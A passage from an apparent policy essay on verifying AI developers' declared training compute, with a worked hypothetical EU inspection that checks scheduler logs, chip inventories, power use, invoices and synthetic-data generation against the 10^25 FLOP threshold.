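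These levels describe an audit of a company's overall safety and security. A compute audit is much narrower, so it could borrow from the higher levels without waiting for all of their technology. Brundage and colleagues include unannounced inspections only at level 4, but competition and tax officials have carried them out for decades without special hardware. An authority with a legal right to the complete scheduler log and the host's records could look for omitted runs now, though it couldn't rule out a sophisticated forgery. Brundage and colleagues also say that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. A legal presumption about unexplained chip-hours would have a similar effect.

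### Training spread over many sites

If a developer can split a training run among many small data centres, inspecting the largest one may reveal only part of the run. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one run, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could combine clusters of around 5,000 chips for a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

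Splitting training across sites doesn't change what the developer has to declare, because the legal thresholds apply to the model and not to the building. Inspectors would need the right to collect logs from every site the developer owns or rents, and to ask hosts about smaller customers. If several companies each contribute some of their chips, Shavit proposes sampling all those chips as though they had one owner, which requires many more inspections. It is unclear whether models trained over slow connections can match the most advanced ones. Staff interviews and chip sales records remain useful however widely the developer spreads the work.

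### Reinforcement learning that looks like ordinary use

In reinforcement learning, much of the compute can go into generating answers for the model to learn from. To a host, this looks very similar to serving customers. Kimpson and colleagues designed the power method for training in which all the chips work in step, so it would probably miss this work.

Reinforcement learning is a problem for Shavit's design too. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their training data before a run starts, which would make a false account of the run harder to construct. But in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data during the run, and Shavit found no obvious solution.

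Inspectors can still check usage records and bills, which cover answers generated for customers but not those generated for training. If a developer attributes 2 million chip-hours to customers but its usage records explain only half of them, it should have to account for the rest. Use by the developer's own staff is harder to check because nobody is billed for it. The developer could record that use too, but inspectors would have to know that the records were complete. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies a similar problem: AI companies could fairly easily screen queries for banned research, but would find it very difficult to prove to outside inspectors that the screening covered everything.

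Cankaya expects that knowing a model's total FLOP, or how a cluster divided its time between training and use, would not be enough to stop secret AI development. That is a fair objection to a treaty that relied only on compute totals, but a compute audit aims only to check a number that the law already requires the developer to calculate.

### Sites nobody declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but the proposals pay less attention to finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this search is the first part of an agreement to become unworkable as dangerous models need less compute, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

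The research group Epoch AI used public sources and satellite images to locate data centres containing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, but knowing the owner doesn't tell an inspector where the chips are. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, so a site too small for satellites to detect reliably could still train a model near the EU threshold.

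Inspection powers help find hidden clusters only indirectly, through leads from the accounts or staff at the declared offices. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits and searches for hidden clusters as supplements because a determined state could defeat them. A company that already has outside auditors would find it harder to conceal a data centre, though it could use a subsidiary or reseller abroad. A hidden cluster of a few hundred chips would add little to the total, so it would matter mainly if the declared figure was already close to the threshold.

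### Theft of secrets through inspectors

A compute inspector rarely needs to open a model's weights, which are the most damaging thing a developer could lose through an inspection. The size of the weights file and the model's settings usually show how many parameters the model has. The scheduler log is less sensitive than the weights, though it reveals research plans.

Arms control inspectors work under similar restrictions. Baker and colleagues note that representatives of the inspected country accompany nuclear inspectors throughout an inspection. An escort could learn which log entries interested the inspectors and warn colleagues, so the inspectors should copy the log before asking about particular jobs. Brundage and colleagues suggest "clean rooms" like those companies use before a merger, where a small team studies confidential records and takes away only its conclusions. Cankaya proposes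 inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch each other.

Inspectors will also remember what they have seen, and one who knew a developer's research plans would be a valuable recruit for another developer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited. For compute inspectors, the waiting period should also cover that company's competitors, and the authority would have to pay enough for inspectors to accept it.

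## A worked inspection of a compute claim

Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a new language model, 20% below the EU threshold. The case is invented, but its figures for chip speed, power and utilisation come from published sources. The model is dense and has 100 billion parameters. The developer reports training it on 13.3 trillion tokens. Since 1 March the developer has rented 16,384 H100 chips in an EU data centre, where it runs its own scheduler. It finished the model on 3 May.

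In this example, an authority picks the developer for a random check, and the authority's inspectors have every power they need. Current EU law, however, would not let them enter premises to check a model's compute.

### Checking the claim on paper

The inspectors start with the formula based on parameters and tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (13.3 × 10^12) ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The result matches the declaration, but this shows only that the developer's arithmetic is right, because the developer supplied both inputs. The formula also leaves out some work that grows with the length of the training texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared the formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which raised the total from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The same proportional increase would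 bring this developer's figure to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold.

The Commission's 30% margin creates more doubt because its upper end is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The whole margin would fall below the threshold only if the declared figure were below about 7.7 × 10^24.

For the hardware formula, the inspectors use the European Commission's peak speed for the H100, 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 of these chips at 38% to 43% utilisation, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At 40%, the cluster's daily output is:

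16,384 × 86,400 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The declared run would therefore take about 14 days. But the developer attached a summary of its scheduler log to the declaration, and the summary lists 60 busy days. The other 46 days could have supplied about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the declared total.

| Utilisation | FLOP per day | Days for the declared run | Days left to explain | FLOP those days could supply | Extra days of countable work that would reach the threshold |
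|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.2 × 10^23 | 19 | 41 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 5.6 × 10^23 | 14 | 46 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 7.0 × 10^23 | 11 | 49 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.9 |

All three utilisation rates are realistic. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, measured 56% on H100s, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 55% for a ByteDance system with 12,288 chips. Low utilisation alone can't explain the gap, because the declared training would have filled 60 days only at 9.5%, well below the usual range.

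The developer may have spent most of the 46 days on work it doesn't have to count, such as serving customers. But at 40% utilisation, less than four days of countable work would put the model over the threshold, so the inspectors need an explanation for nearly all of the 46 days.

Erben and colleagues report that the two formulas normally agree within a factor of two, and suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Sixty days at 40% would be about four times the declared figure, which is a good reason to look at the records but doesn't prove that the declaration was false.

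### Preservation order and arrival

The authority serves a preservation order on the developer and the host at the same time, just before the inspectors enter. The order covers scheduler entries, training logs, saved weights, generated data, staff messages and power readings since 1 March.

Some of this material may already have been deleted for legitimate reasons. Meta's saved copies of Llama 3 took up to 4 gigabytes per chip, or about 65 terabytes for 16,384 chips, so a developer might well delete old ones. If a script deleted them on a fixed schedule, inspectors can confirm that from the script's history. The developer would have more to explain if someone deleted them by hand on the morning of the inspection.

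On arrival, the inspectors list the jobs that are running and have an administrator open the scheduler's settings. If half the cluster goes idle while they are still at reception, the cause could be maintenance, which interrupted Llama 3's training at least once a day. A work order from before the visit would confirm this.

### Counting the chips

With eight chips in each server, the inventory should list 2,048 servers. The inspectors don't need to open them all. If 5% of the entries were wrong, each server picked at random would have a 95% chance of being correct, and the chance of picking 59 correct ones in a row would be:

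0.95^59 ≈ 0.05

A sample of 59 therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong entry. If only 1% of entries were wrong, the same sample would include a wrong one less than half the time, and the inspectors would need to check 299 servers to have the same 95% chance.

For this case, 59 is enough. Even if 5% of the chips were twice as fast as declared, the cluster's capacity would rise by only 5%, which could not account for 46 days.

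The inspectors compare the serial number on each chip with the one its software reports, since Shavit notes that both are usually available. They also pick some servers from the floor and check that the inventory lists them. Extra racks may belong to another customer, or the developer may have used them for something else. Meta used at most 16,384 of the roughly 24,000 chips in its cluster to train Llama 3.

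A serial number that doesn't match may just mean the host replaced a broken part. Faulty chips and chip memory caused 220 of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3's training. The repair record and the supplier's delivery note should show the old number and the new one. If they don't, the inspectors should enlarge the sample before they reject the inventory.

### Copying and reading the log

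The inspectors copy the full scheduler log and group its jobs by the labels the engineers gave them. The table shows each group's compute in days of whole-cluster use.

| Label | Days | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Does it count? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 14 | 8.0 × 10^24 | Yes, and the developer declared it | Tokens processed and training speed |
| Abandoned first attempt | 9 | 5.0 × 10^24 | Only if the final model reused its weights | The final run's starting weights |
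| Small experiments | 6 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Not if the model gained only from what staff learnt | Results, and a check that nothing was reused |
| Testing | 5 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | Test reports |
| Serving customers | 20 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Usage records and customers' bills |
| Batch inference | 6 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Depends on what happened to the output | Where the output files went |

"Inference" means running a trained model rather than training it, and "batch" means in bulk. The FLOP column is only a rough guide because chip utilisation varies widely with the kind of work. Baker and colleagues give a range from under 1% to around 90%.

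The training log is the best check on the main run. At 40% utilisation the cluster would process about 10.8 million tokens a second, compared with about 2.6 million if the developer had spread the same training over 60 days. Interruptions make little difference. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, and a similar loss here would lengthen the run from 14 days to 16.

The chips' counters might appear to contradict the declaration, because they include repeated calculations that the developer may leave out. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 10^25 FLOP run for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The same ratio here would produce a reading of 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold even though the run would not exceed it under the Commission's rules. If the 40% came from those counters, the declared run would also take about a week longer.

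That ratio is high but possible. *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites a run on 6,144 of Google's chips with utilisation of 46.2% excluding repeated calculations and 57.8% including them, which is a quarter higher. The settings in the training code would show how much the developer repeated, and the inspectors could rerun a few training steps to confirm it.

For the abandoned attempt, the inspectors instead check whether the final run started from its weights, because the European Commission wants developers to count the compute behind any existing weights they start from. A new model normally starts with random weights and predicts very badly at first. If the final run's first recorded errors were low, the developer probably continued from the abandoned model, and the nine days spent on it would count. Here the errors start high and the earliest saved weights look random, so the inspectors accept that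 the developer started again.

The inspectors also copy any routine readings from the chips, such as power use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used similar readings to distinguish training from other work without slowing the chips down. If the monitoring system kept such readings, they could help test the label on the 20 customer days.

### Checking the power

Each H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 1.82 to allow for other equipment such as processors, storage and network switches, and by 1.14 for cooling and other loads in the building. That gives about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. Since servers tend to draw less than their rating, 1.4 kilowatts is a reasonable figure for this check.

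At that rate, the cluster would use about 33 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 60 busy days and 8 GWh in 14. But idle chips also use electricity. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured 1.86 kilowatts for an idle server with eight H100s and a median of 7.9 kilowatts while it trained a language model. If the chips had been busy for 14 days and idle for the other 46, the cluster would have used about 13 GWh.

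Suppose the host's meter recorded 29 GWh for the 60 days. Based on the measurements by Latif and colleagues, a fully busy cluster would need about 27 GWh. A higher Epoch AI estimate of overheads, based on newer machines at peak load, would raise that to about 40 GWh. Even with those overheads, a cluster that was idle for 46 days would have used only about 16 GWh. The reading therefore shows that the chips were working for most of the period, which supports the log.

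If the reading had been too high, the meter might also have covered another customer's servers. The wiring plan would show which machines the meter covered. The inspectors could also add up the chips' own power readings, which are accurate to about 5%, according to documentation cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026).

The inspectors can't convert the 29 GWh into FLOP because energy use also depends on how a model is trained. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, changing only the number of images processed at a time, and one run used four times as much energy as the other.

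A recording of the power rhythm would not establish what the chips did on the 20 customer days either. Kimpson and colleagues simulated customer queries that arrived in waves, about once a second, and all three of their detection rules misclassified them as training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, but they used a probe that took 10 million readings a second on a single chip, and nobody would have had one attached in March. The usage records would be more useful.

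### Comparing the host's invoices

The host billed the developer for 64 days, or 25.2 million chip-hours. The scheduler log accounts for 23.6 million. The remaining 1.6 million equal four days' use of the whole cluster, from 1 to 4 March. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could have performed 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in those four days, enough to take the declared total over the threshold.

The host says that it was testing the new servers before handing them over, and that under the contract the rental began on the first day of testing. The inspectors can't confirm this from the meter, because a hardware stress test uses about as much power as training. Latif and colleagues measured a difference of less than 1%.

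The host's test reports would be good evidence, and so would the date it first gave the developer's staff logins. If nobody at the developer could log in until 5 March, the developer can't have trained anything on the cluster before then.

### Questioning the engineers

Only the batch inference and part of the customer work are still in doubt. Baker and colleagues point out that when researchers use a cluster for undeclared work, the people who manage the cluster may also know about it. The inspectors therefore speak separately to the engineer who submitted the batch jobs, the cluster's manager and the person who assembled the training data.

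The manager thinks the jobs were for a customer. The other two explain that an earlier model was writing practice problems and solutions for the new one. The earlier model produced 11 trillion tokens, and the team kept the best tenth. Those 1.1 trillion tokens are part of the 13.3 trillion in the declaration, but the developer didn't count the compute that produced them.

Under the Commission's guidelines, it should have counted all 11 trillion, including the discarded ones, because the data were never public. Suppose the earlier model also had 100 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the text took:

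2 × (100 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is now about 1.02 × 10^25. Inspectors should be able to confirm the number of tokens from the generation logs, and the figure is plausible for the hardware because it implies 26% utilisation over the six days.

The omission could be an honest mistake. A developer that counted only the text it kept would arrive at 8.2 × 10^24 and think it was safely below the threshold. A developer that had read Erben and colleagues might have left out synthetic data altogether, as they recommended in principle, although they acknowledged that the AI Act's recitals support counting it. Messages from March would show whether anyone at the developer had raised the question, and what answer they got.

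If the generation logs had not survived, the inspectors would have to estimate the compute from the six days of chip time and the utilisation rate. The total would be under the threshold at 20% utilisation (9.7 × 10^24) but over it at 30% (1.05 × 10^25) and 50% (1.22 × 10^25). The preservation order may therefore affect the outcome more than the chip count does.

### What the inspectors may conclude

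The inspectors can conclude that the main training run was about as large as the developer declared, because the token count, the training speed and the scheduler log all support that figure, and the invoices and power readings are consistent with it. The inspectors can also conclude that the developer left out work it should have counted, and that the model is probably over the threshold. The total is only 2% above 10^25, but the more detailed calculation would raise it further.

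Whether the developer broke the rules is less certain. The actual total is 27% above the declared one, so the developer could argue that its estimate was within the permitted margin. The Commission could answer that it allows the margin because compute is hard to measure, not to let developers leave out a whole category of work. That seems the better reading of the guidelines, but a court might disagree. In any case, the developer now knows that the model has probably crossed the threshold, so the developer should notify the Commission within two weeks.

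The inspectors can't conclude from the numbers that anyone lied. They would need a message or a consistent account from staff showing that the developer knew the synthetic data counted.

The inspectors also can't treat every unexplained hour as training, unless the law creates that presumption. Suppose the usage records and bills cover 18 of the 20 customer days, and the developer's own staff may have used the model on the other two. At 40% utilisation, two days of training would add 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the inspectors should report a total of about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, or up to 1.13 × 10^25 if the two days were spent on training. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then investigating the doubtful part more closely. Here, the inspectors would ask for the staff's usage logs for those two days.

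The inspectors' conclusions apply only to this cluster. They have found no sign of training elsewhere but have not ruled it out.
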